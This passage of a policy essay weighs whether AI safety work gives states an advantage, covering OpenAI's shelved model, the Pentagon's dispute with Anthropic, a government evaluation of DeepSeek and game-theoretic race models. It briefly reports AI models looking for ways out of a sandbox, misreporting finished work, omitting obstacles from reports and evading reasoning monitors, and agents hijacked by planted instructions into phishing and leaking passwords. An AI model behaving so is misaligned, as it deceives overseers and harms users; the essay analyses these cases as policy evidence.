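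A buyer would count these as product defects as well as dangers. An officer can't use a planning system that reports finishing work it never did. But OpenAI had also made the model more persistent, and Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

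OpenAI has described the trade-off in another model, which could work towards a goal for a long time through repeated attempts. On a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the model came up with a new way to adjust the speed of learning. But when it hit the limits of its sandbox, it often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

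Persistence is therefore both a capability that users want and a source of risk. The ideal model keeps working on a hard problem but stops at a boundary it must not cross. A developer that can train both behaviors has a better product than one that has to choose between them. AE Studio could fairly cite this as a case where alignment research would improve the product. At the end of September, though, OpenAI was not satisfied that it had achieved both, and it gave up the release.

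The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a new model. They may have lost less than this delay suggests, because the model they received was newer. OpenAI claimed that Astra beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

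It is harder to show that the delay made the model safer. According to OpenAI's own safety report, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI may have avoided releasing a worse model, but the one it released was not clearly better behaved than GPT-6 Astra on these measures.

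### The evidence by kind of work

The claim that safety work improves AI is strongest for reliability. Feedback training made models more useful, and the Hugging Face agents wasted days because they pursued the wrong goal. Safety work sometimes reduces performance, as the losses in reading comprehension and reasoning show, but a careful developer can often reduce those losses. By themselves, though, the gains from safety work improve a state's AI only in absolute terms, not relative to a rival's.

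Security work takes time and computing power and does little to improve a model's performance. Its benefit is preventing theft, escapes and the emergency stops that follow them. OpenAI has published the length of its pauses, but *Path to Astra* and the company's August accounts contain no estimate of the delays that its new defences will prevent. A minister can reasonably believe that the defences save time overall, but can't say how much without such an estimate.

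The claim that safety work improves performance fails almost by definition when that work consists of restraint, because a shelved model is no use to anyone outside the laboratory. Restricting some of a model's abilities can still win permission to release the rest, as it seems to have done for Astra. Without the limits, Astra might have reached customers later or sooner, depending on what OpenAI and Washington would have tolerated.

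To measure this directly, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with the safety work and once without, and compare how well each did its job and how long each took to reach users. The classifier studies come close to this for one safeguard. For a whole frontier model, the experiment would be very expensive, and the company would have to build the unsafe version.

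## Whether trust wins soldiers, allies and buyers

Safety work that builds trust in a model can help a state even if it doesn't make the model better at its job, because soldiers, allies and foreign customers who would have avoided the model start to use it.

### From testing to use

In an army, trust in an AI system builds in stages. Engineers test the system in realistic combat conditions and report how often it fails. Commanders who believe the report give the system real tasks, and troops train with it until they know when to rely on it. The army then gains whatever speed or accuracy the system adds, but it gains an advantage over its rival only if the rival's troops have worse AI or use it less well.

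How much trust a commander needs depends on what a failure would cost. Let q be the chance, in the commander's judgement, that the system does the job correctly, B the benefit if it does, and L the loss if it doesn't. Using the system makes sense when:

qB > (1 − q)L, or q > L / (B + L)

In supply planning, a bad plan might do about as much harm as a good one does good, so a system is worth using if it is right more than 50 per cent of the time. If a failure means shooting down a friendly aircraft, and the commander considers that 999 times as bad as a success is good, the system has to be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

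Testing to that standard is slow because engineers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The trials also have to resemble the war that the army ends up fighting.

More trust isn't always better. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to take its advice. People with a little experience relied on it too much, though this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most about AI. The participants were civilians under no threat, so the result applies only loosely to officers. But the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 also believed a machine's wrong classification. Safety work helps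 an army when it matches soldiers' trust to the system's performance, which sometimes means lowering that trust.

People also use AI that they don't trust. In a 2023 survey experiment in PLOS ONE, Sarah Kreps and three co-authors found that Americans' support for using AI exceeded their trust in it, with the largest gap for police surveillance. They also asked about other uses, including armed drones. Fear of missing out partly explained the gap, and a minister feels a similar fear on hearing that China is ahead. If that fear is strong enough, an army will adopt AI without waiting for proof that it is safe.

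### The Pentagon's two strategies

The US Defense Department once had an AI strategy based on trust. In June 2022, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which made "warfighter trust" one of its six basic tenets. Under it, soldiers would get training, and engineers would build a testing framework that included live monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.

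Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy on 9 January 2026 that ranks slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. In it, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, aims to field the latest models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation" among the possible blockers to rapid fielding and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

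| | 2022 strategy | 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **How soldiers come to rely on AI** | Training, testing and monitoring give them grounds for trust | They get the newest models, and developers update the models after feedback |
| **Testing** | Part of the means of building trust | A possible obstacle to fielding |
| **Limits on use** | The department's own ethical principles, such as being able to switch off a misbehaving system | The law, with no further limits from the supplier |

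Defense One (2026) reported that the new strategy treats "responsible AI" itself as a blocker, but the text differs slightly from that account. Hegseth keeps the phrase but redefines it under a separate heading, "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", where he rejects models with ideological "tuning" and suppliers' limits on lawful military use. His treatment of testing matters more for reliability than this redefinition does.

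Hegseth also has an implicit theory of trust. He wants soldiers to try AI in the field, report problems within days and get a better version before the enemy can adapt. This could work well for supply planning, where mistakes do little harm and happen often enough to learn from. It suits a missile battery badly, because a fault that appears once in 1,000 firings may not show up until it kills someone. If a new model arrives every 30 days, engineers would need 100 faultless trials a day to reach 3,000 before the next one.

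His plan for measuring success adds to the problem, because the department will decide which AI projects to keep funding mainly by how much people use them and how they affect missions. Measuring mission effects should catch some failures, but measuring use rewards a project when soldiers rely on it, whether or not they should.

Still, he is right that slow testing puts an army at a disadvantage. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, the American military can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its model. If certification takes 12 months and American models are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, American soldiers will be using models about five months behind the newest Chinese ones. Unlike Hegseth, the article concludes that an army needs models tested for a particular task rather than the latest ones. An adviser could satisfy both by asking for more test ranges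 and engineers, so that testing is faster but still holds models to the kind of fixed thresholds Khlaaf and Myers West want.

### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon is the best-documented case of a company with a reputation for safety selling to a military. The two sides disagree about what the quarrel means, but they dispute few of the events described in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

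American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed more than those for ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits by technical means or see directly how the military was using Claude. At the time, the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security risk.

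In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American soldiers and civilians, and that mass surveillance of Americans violates their rights. The adviser could put only the weapons argument to a minister who cares about nothing except winning.

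Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

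About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and made it formal on 3 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost until it found a replacement, because major combat operations were under way.

Anthropic sued under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government first claimed that Anthropic kept a back door into Claude after delivery, but it dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had become increasingly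 hostile in the press. The judge did not believe that officials feared sabotage, because they had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and were discussing work with its newer model, Mythos.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas this one covers "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The majority thought it reasonable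 for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

The evidence of refusals was thin. The researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which has stricter safeguards. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nothing in the California record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. The majority also shared a more general worry that Judge Gregory Katsas had raised at the hearing in May. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same worry applies to any large model, including the ones the Pentagon bought instead.

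On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, which Lawfare published two days later, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing.

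### Why an army wants reliability and refuses restraint

Anthropic and the Pentagon could have agreed that Claude was not ready to fire weapons by itself. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out that use, which would have turned a judgement about reliability into a binding restriction, while Hegseth wanted to make the judgement himself. Officers are used to equipment that fails in certain conditions, and they expect the manufacturer to describe those conditions and let them decide whether to use the equipment.

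Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) makes the military's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of something the military depends on. Anthropic would answer that it knows the model's faults better than any buyer. In January, Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding how the models behave, not from second-guessing the department's operations.

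The appeals court looked at how Anthropic trains Claude because a refusal trained into a model can stop a soldier in the middle of a battle, which a contract clause can't do. A developer would say that a model that declines a dangerous request is behaving safely, but an officer who needed the answer would call the refusal a malfunction. Katzke and Futerman want AI that refuses unlawful orders, and a military lawyer might too, but no developer can guarantee that the model will refuse only those. An adviser who promises the minister "trustworthy" AI should therefore say whether it will obey every order or refuse some.

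Anthropic's supporters have made the advantage argument in court. In October, former officials including the former CIA director Leon Panetta urged the appeals court to rehear the case. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that they and a group of Catholic theologians claimed the company's position strengthens America's global lead in AI. A filing by 17 former national security officials warned that developers will stop adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they cite the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as a sign of what the country could lose. But the military wants Mythos for its cybersecurity skill, so that interest shows that excluding a capable supplier is harmful but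 is little evidence of whether the supplier's restraint has any value.

Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) presents the affair as ironic. Anthropic had helped persuade Washington that frontier AI is powerful enough to need the kind of controls governments put on dangerous weapons. Officials could then reply that something so powerful should not be left to a private company.

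The dispute doesn't refute the argument that reliability wins trust. Anthropic said that, apart from the argument over limits, it had heard only praise from its government customers for Claude's performance. Soldiers and analysts were willing to use the model, but their political leaders removed it.

### When a dependable weapon alarms the rival

Military AI that is reliable enough to reassure an army's own commanders may frighten its rivals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree with Katzke and Futerman that a state close to controlling a very powerful AI should expect threats of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they write that this sabotage could range from cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run to the bombing of data centres. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists.

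One of their examples is AI that can find nuclear submarines. Submarines deter an attack because some of them would survive it and strike back. Suppose a rival has ten at sea, and an American system has the same independent chance r of finding each one. The chance that it finds all ten is:

r¹⁰

If r is 60 per cent, that chance is about 0.6 per cent, and the rival can still rely on its deterrent. If engineers raise r to 99 per cent, the chance rises to 90 per cent. The engineers might see this as ordinary reliability work, but the rival could see it as preparation for a first strike. It might respond by building more submarines, putting its missiles on higher alert or attacking the system before it is ready. America could then be less secure than when the system was poor.

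Most reliability work does not pose this threat. A Patriot battery that stops shooting at friendly aircraft does not weaken China's ability to defend itself, and a warning system that raises fewer false alarms makes both countries safer. The minister needs to ask what the weapon would do if it worked perfectly. If it would disarm the rival, making it more reliable is dangerous because it brings closer the point at which the weapon could do so.

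### DeepSeek and safety as a sales argument

Washington has tried to use safety as a commercial argument against a Chinese competitor. On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

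| What CAISI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an agent from its task | Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey, on average |
| Plainly malicious requests, using a common trick to get around safeguards | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent, the American models with 8 per cent |
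| False or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many |
| Cost of reaching a similar level of performance | GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less, on average, than DeepSeek's best model |

In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

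CAISI had an obvious interest in the result, but the gaps are too large for a slight bias in the tests to explain. A company whose agent hands over its passwords suffers the loss itself, so it has a selfish reason to pay for resistance to hijacking. A buyer with harmless intentions gains little from a model that refuses malicious requests, because if the model helps a stranger commit a crime, the victim suffers and the buyer may never hear of it. The buyer also loses a little whenever the model refuses a harmless request by mistake.

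A selfish buyer will choose the cheaper, less secure model if:

saving per task > extra chance of a hijack × cost of a hijack

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cheaper model saves 20 cents a task, that attackers hijack the American agent once in 100,000 tasks and the cheaper one 12 times as often, and that each hijack costs $10,000. The cheaper model then adds $1.10 of expected loss to each task, which is more than it saves. But if the model only summarises public documents and has no access to anything valuable, a hijack costs almost nothing, and the buyer should choose the cheaper model.

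The evaluation also combined arguments about safety and price. If CAISI was right that GPT-5-mini is both safer and cheaper for the same work, a customer who bought it would not have paid anything extra for safety. The minister could not learn from that sale whether safety attracts buyers. To find out, the minister would need a case in which customers chose the safer model even though it cost more or did the job slightly worse.

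### The spread of cheap open models

Buyers have given the adviser little encouragement since then. CAISI itself noted that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. The Cipher Brief reports more than 700 million downloads of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, and over 180,000 models that other developers have derived from it. Another Chinese company, MiniMax, earns about 70 per cent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad. The article's explanation is that Chinese companies seldom try to have the best model, and instead offer one that is good enough and compete on price and speed.

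Download counts exaggerate use, because one developer can download the same model many times and stop using it after a day. They also don't measure what buyers would have paid for a safer model. But if safety strongly attracted customers, models that did so badly in CAISI's tests should have struggled to spread at all.

In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) thinks that American companies give much more attention to safety and ethics than Chinese ones do. But he thinks cheap, authoritarian AI is more likely to outcompete slightly more sophisticated American products, especially in poorer countries, where China has an advantage on price. He doesn't support this forecast with sales figures, and new safety reports from Chinese companies may narrow the difference he describes.

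Buyers may care whether they can trust a model to stay available and under their control, which CAISI didn't measure. The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese open models are becoming the usual basis for "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a country can run for itself. A government that downloads Qwen can keep its data on its own servers, and nobody in Beijing can switch the model off. An American model that runs on American servers may behave better, but Washington could cut off access to it. In 2026, foreign governments saw Trump's officials hold back one American model and ban US agencies from using another. An ally might reasonably decide that a less secure model is less risky if it controls the model itself.

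Allied governments have acted on some dangers. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and Australia banned it from government devices a few days later. Both were worried about where users' data would go, so these decisions are evidence that security influences allies, but not that alignment does. Neither decision stops a private company in Italy or Australia from downloading DeepSeek's model and running it on its own computers.

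Drexel cites a more hopeful precedent for winning over allies. In 1953, President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology. It made America look like the responsible superpower and forced the Soviet Union into a costly competition to build reactors abroad. But America was offering something other countries wanted, so an ally might be more grateful for help in running and testing AI at home than for proof that an American company's model is well behaved.

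### Europe's bet on trustworthy AI

The European Union has made the boldest claim that trust wins buyers. When the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI in April 2019, its vice-president Andrus Ansip said that ethical AI could become "a competitive advantage for Europe". In a February 2020 white paper, the Commission reasoned that clear rules would make consumers and businesses trust AI and therefore adopt it faster.

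The resulting law, the AI Act, took effect in stages from August 2024. Its most demanding general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess borrowers or help the police. Their developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI built into products already covered by safety rules, such as medical devices. Shortly before the first date, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the two start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

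One explanation for the delay is that Europe was not ready. The bodies writing the technical standards had fallen behind, and several governments had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the law. Without finished standards, companies can't easily prove that they comply. The Commission's first proposal for the Omnibus, in November 2025, supports this explanation, because it would have let the duties begin sooner if the standards were ready. On this view, the delay protects the strategy of competing on trust, because half-prepared rules would have caused confusion without reassuring anyone.

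Others attribute it to cost. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a September 2024 report on competitiveness that regulation was holding back European technology companies. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years. The US government was also pressing for less regulation. Vice President Vance had attacked excessive AI regulation at the Paris summit that February, and in August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies.

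These explanations are compatible, and late standards gave politicians who disliked the cost a respectable reason to postpone it. Mistral's signature is the hardest fact to reconcile with the trust route. If European rules gave European AI a commercial advantage, Mistral should have been among the first to profit, but it asked for more time. But a company pays for its own compliance immediately, while any increase in public trust comes later and is shared with every other seller. A company can therefore want a delay even if the rules would be good for the industry.

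Because the high-risk rules were postponed, nobody knows yet whether they would have brought in customers, either. A fair test would compare how quickly European hospitals, banks and employers adopt AI before and after the duties begin, and whether buyers outside Europe start to prefer systems that meet them. Even a good result might not put Europe ahead, because the Act applies to every company that sells in the European market. An American or Chinese developer that complies can offer customers the same assurance as Mistral.

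## Whether cheaper safety makes a race less dangerous

Suppose the adviser succeeds, Washington funds alignment research, and engineers find a cheap way to make powerful AI systems much safer. The minister can then approve a system that looked too dangerous to use last year. This is how safety gives a state an advantage on the permission route, as Aschenbrenner promised. But the newly approved system is more powerful than the one it replaces, and may still be more dangerous.

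Economists call this risk compensation, which means taking more risks because a safety improvement has made each one less dangerous. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that uses AI as its main example, traces the idea to a 1975 study in which Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out car safety improvements by driving more dangerously. The essay suggests that RLHF may have had a similar effect by making models reliable enough that some companies felt comfortable releasing more capable ones. If so, RLHF, AE Studio's main example of safety improving performance, is also an example of risk compensation.

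The minister may not mind, since the adviser promised a more powerful system. But an advocate who wants to prevent a catastrophe has to ask how much of the extra safety the race will cancel out.

### A race that can end in a shared disaster

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, analyses a race between two states for a technology that could harm them both. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology and may move up a level by chance over time. In each period, both states see each other's level, then decide whether to wait or use the technology, and which version to use. The most powerful version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning but is also the most likely to cause a disaster. A state that knows enough can choose a weaker version, which it understands better. A state at the top level has mastered the technology and can use it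 safely, which gives states a reason to wait.

The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. The letter e stands for enmity, or how bad a state thinks its rival's victory would be. It is always less than 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

A safety improvement has two opposite effects in this model. It directly makes a state less likely to cause a disaster if the state keeps using the same version. But through risk compensation, it may also lead a state to use a version it had been avoiding, which then puts pressure on its rival to do the same.

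In one numerical example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20 per cent each time a state uses it, both states wait. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard waits while the leader uses a weaker version. Below 17 per cent, each state uses the most powerful version it has. An advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to stop waiting and use their most powerful versions. The total risk of disaster is lowest when the most powerful version is either very safe or so dangerous that neither state uses it.

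Stafford and colleagues find that safety advances start to reduce total risk sooner when enmity is high, while the technology is still fairly dangerous. A state that dreads losing will use a dangerous system anyway, so making that system safer reduces the danger directly. When enmity is low, the states are already cautious, and an advance has to be larger before it does more good than harm. In their model, though, greater enmity itself either raises the total risk or leaves it unchanged.

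They also find that a close race is sometimes safer than one with a clear leader. When enmity is high, a laggard with a reasonable chance of winning with its existing technology will gamble, but it would be more careful if it caught up. A laggard with no real chance gives up, and the danger falls. This matters for the advantage argument because a state that gains the promised advantage leaves its rival further behind. China, about seven months behind by Epoch's estimate, looks more like a capable laggard than a hopeless one. Whether it would gamble depends on how much it fears an American victory.

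### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A state can choose between a cautious AI system and a fast one, while its rival's behaviour stays the same. The cautious system has a 2 per cent risk of causing a disaster and, if there is no disaster, wins the race with a probability of 0.4. The fast system has a 20 per cent risk and wins with a probability of 0.6. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −2. If d is the risk of disaster and w the chance of winning without one, the state expects:

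payoff = (1 − d) · [w − (1 − w) · e] − 2d

Researchers then cut the fast system's risk from 20 to 8 per cent. What happens next depends on how bad losing is:

| | Losing is worth 0 | Losing is worth −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from the cautious system (2% risk)** | 0.352 | −0.53 |
| **Payoff from the fast system before the advance (20% risk)** | 0.08 | −0.40 |
| **Payoff from the fast system after the advance (8% risk)** | 0.392 | −0.16 |
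| **What the state chooses** | Cautious before, fast after | Fast before and after |
| **Actual risk of disaster** | Rises from 2% to 8% | Falls from 20% to 8% |

The state that doesn't mind losing switches to the fast system, because 0.392 is more than 0.352. It is better off by its own reckoning, and the minister would count the research as a success, but everybody else faces four times the risk of disaster. The state that dreads losing was already using the fast system, so in its case the same research makes everybody safer.

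The state in the middle column switches to the fast system once that system's risk falls below about 9.5 per cent. From then until the risk reaches 2 per cent, the world is more dangerous than it was before the research began. A half-finished safety programme can therefore be worse than none, although a complete one is better. The state in the right-hand column can also respond to an advance by taking more risk, but it would switch at 26.5 per cent, when the technology is much more dangerous.

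The table also shows that the way advocates argue for safety research can increase the risk. Suppose the state starts out cautious and unafraid of losing, and the adviser wins funding by describing how terrible a Chinese victory would be. If the minister comes to value losing at −1.5, the state adopts the fast system immediately, and the risk rises from 2 to 20 per cent. When the research succeeds, the risk falls to 8 per cent, which is still four times its original level. Critics of race language make much the same complaint, but don't quantify it.

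*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simpler game, in which two players decide whether to let AI improve itself and a number, r, measures how risky that is. When r is 3/2, going ahead harms even the player who does it, so neither should. At 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both players go ahead even though both would be better off if neither did. At 1/4, going ahead is good for both. A safety advance that lowered r from 3/2 to 3/4 would therefore leave both players worse off, and only a further advance would help them.

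### How much of the benefit survives

The worked example makes a reversal look easy because the state has only two systems to choose from. If it could choose from a range of speeds, it might respond to the advance by going only slightly faster.

Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model with Trager, thinks risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of a safety advance without eliminating it, as with seat belts and bicycle helmets. Competition can reduce the benefit further and may eliminate it. But the group thinks an advance is highly unlikely to raise total risk in practice. In its model, total risk rises only if the advance works equally well at every level of performance and the chance of winning follows a particular formula.

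*Notes on risk compensation* shows how a complete loss of the benefit could happen even without a rival. Let C be how capable a developer makes its system, S the amount of safety work that others have done, and P the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Suppose that P depends only on the ratio x = C/S, so that twice as much safety work allows twice the capability at the same risk. If success is worth C to the developer and a catastrophe is worth 0, the developer expects:

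C · P(C/S) = S · x · P(x)

Extra safety work doesn't change the ratio of capability to safety work that is best for the developer. When others double the safety work, the developer doubles its system's capability, and the risk stays the same. If the developer also values life without AI more than a catastrophe, it builds nothing when there is little safety work. Once there is enough to make building worthwhile, further safety work raises the risk.

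This result depends on the developer always standing to gain from more capability. The essay contrasts aeroplanes with NASCAR racing. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes, so early safety work increased the number of accidents by getting more people to fly. Later work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain by flying recklessly. In NASCAR, driving slightly faster can decide who wins, and studies find especially strong evidence that drivers give up safety for speed.

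A race between states resembles NASCAR while a slightly faster system could decide it, and aviation once both sides are using the best systems they can build. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit the performance boundary and finds that safety advances always reduce risk there, because developers can't easily go faster. So safety research helps most when developers care least about safety, provided they still adopt its results.

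American behaviour in 2026 fits both descriptions. The Pentagon's January strategy puts speed ahead of alignment, so alignment research should reduce the danger from systems that the Pentagon would have fielded anyway. But Trump's officials held back a model in April, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn. Better safeguards might have put both into use sooner, and risk compensation does most harm in such cases. A minister deciding which research to fund could therefore start with research on systems that the armed forces already use.

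How a government pays for safety matters too. A company could use the computing credits that AE Studio proposes to build stronger models. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, doubling all of a developer's computing multiplies its safety by:

2^(α − θβ)

As before, α and β measure how productive computing is for safety and for performance, and θ sets the safety tax. If α and β are both one half and θ is 2, a developer that doubles its computing is about 71 per cent as safe as it was, unless it shifts a larger share of that computing to safety. When identical developers compete, cheaper computing for all of them makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β.

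Subsidising a single developer can reduce the chance of disaster, but only if the subsidy is large. With a big enough subsidy, the developer can win without neglecting safety, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero. A small subsidy to a company that is only somewhat more careful than its competitors often increases that chance. Credits that companies could spend only on safety would avoid part of the problem, though a company might respond by moving its own computing from safety to performance.

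### An experiment with a simulated race

These models assume that decision-makers weigh risks correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The 338 participants, recruited online, played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and players who tied shared the prize.

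Unsafe choices carried a risk of a setback at the end of the race:

risk of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Only winners and players who tied could have a setback, and those who did lost everything they had earned in the race.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered a prediction that a higher maximum risk would make people choose Safe more often, but the groups facing maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent chose Unsafe about equally often. Participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added a group facing a maximum risk of 10 per cent. After the first round, the two higher-risk groups chose Unsafe less often than this group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

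The group facing a maximum risk of 60 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as the group facing 90 per cent, so people did not seem to compensate for lower risk by acting less safely. The one-third cut in maximum risk should therefore have cut the risk of setbacks by about a third, which is mildly good news for safety research.

But the rules of the game may explain the result. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and a player chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who never does. That player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize instead of sharing it. The player's risk of losing everything is 10 per cent if the maximum risk is 90 per cent, and just under 7 per cent if the maximum is 60. Anyone considering a single Unsafe choice therefore faced nearly the same decision in both groups.

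The researchers then looked for other patterns that might explain the choices. The strongest was that people copied their rivals. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose Unsafe next.

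Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these exploratory results don't show cause and effect. The results also can't show that competition makes people reckless, because every participant had a rival. They do suggest that a minister may pay more attention to what China has just done than to how dangerous a system is. If so, visible restraint by one side might do more to slow a race than a cheaper safety technique.

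The experiment is still poor evidence about states. About 44 per cent of the participants were from South Africa and 11 per cent from Poland. They played the role of companies and competed for small sums of money. A government has advisers, months to deliberate and voters or party colleagues to answer to. A setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could also hurt the rival and everyone else. Losing the game meant missing a prize, which doesn't represent a state's fear of domination by its enemy.

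AI can't easily fill the gap by standing in for governments. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, and the models behaved very differently from one another. Some could recite the rules but failed to track the state of the race, and changing how a model had to phrase its answer could change what it chose.

### What rivals know about each other

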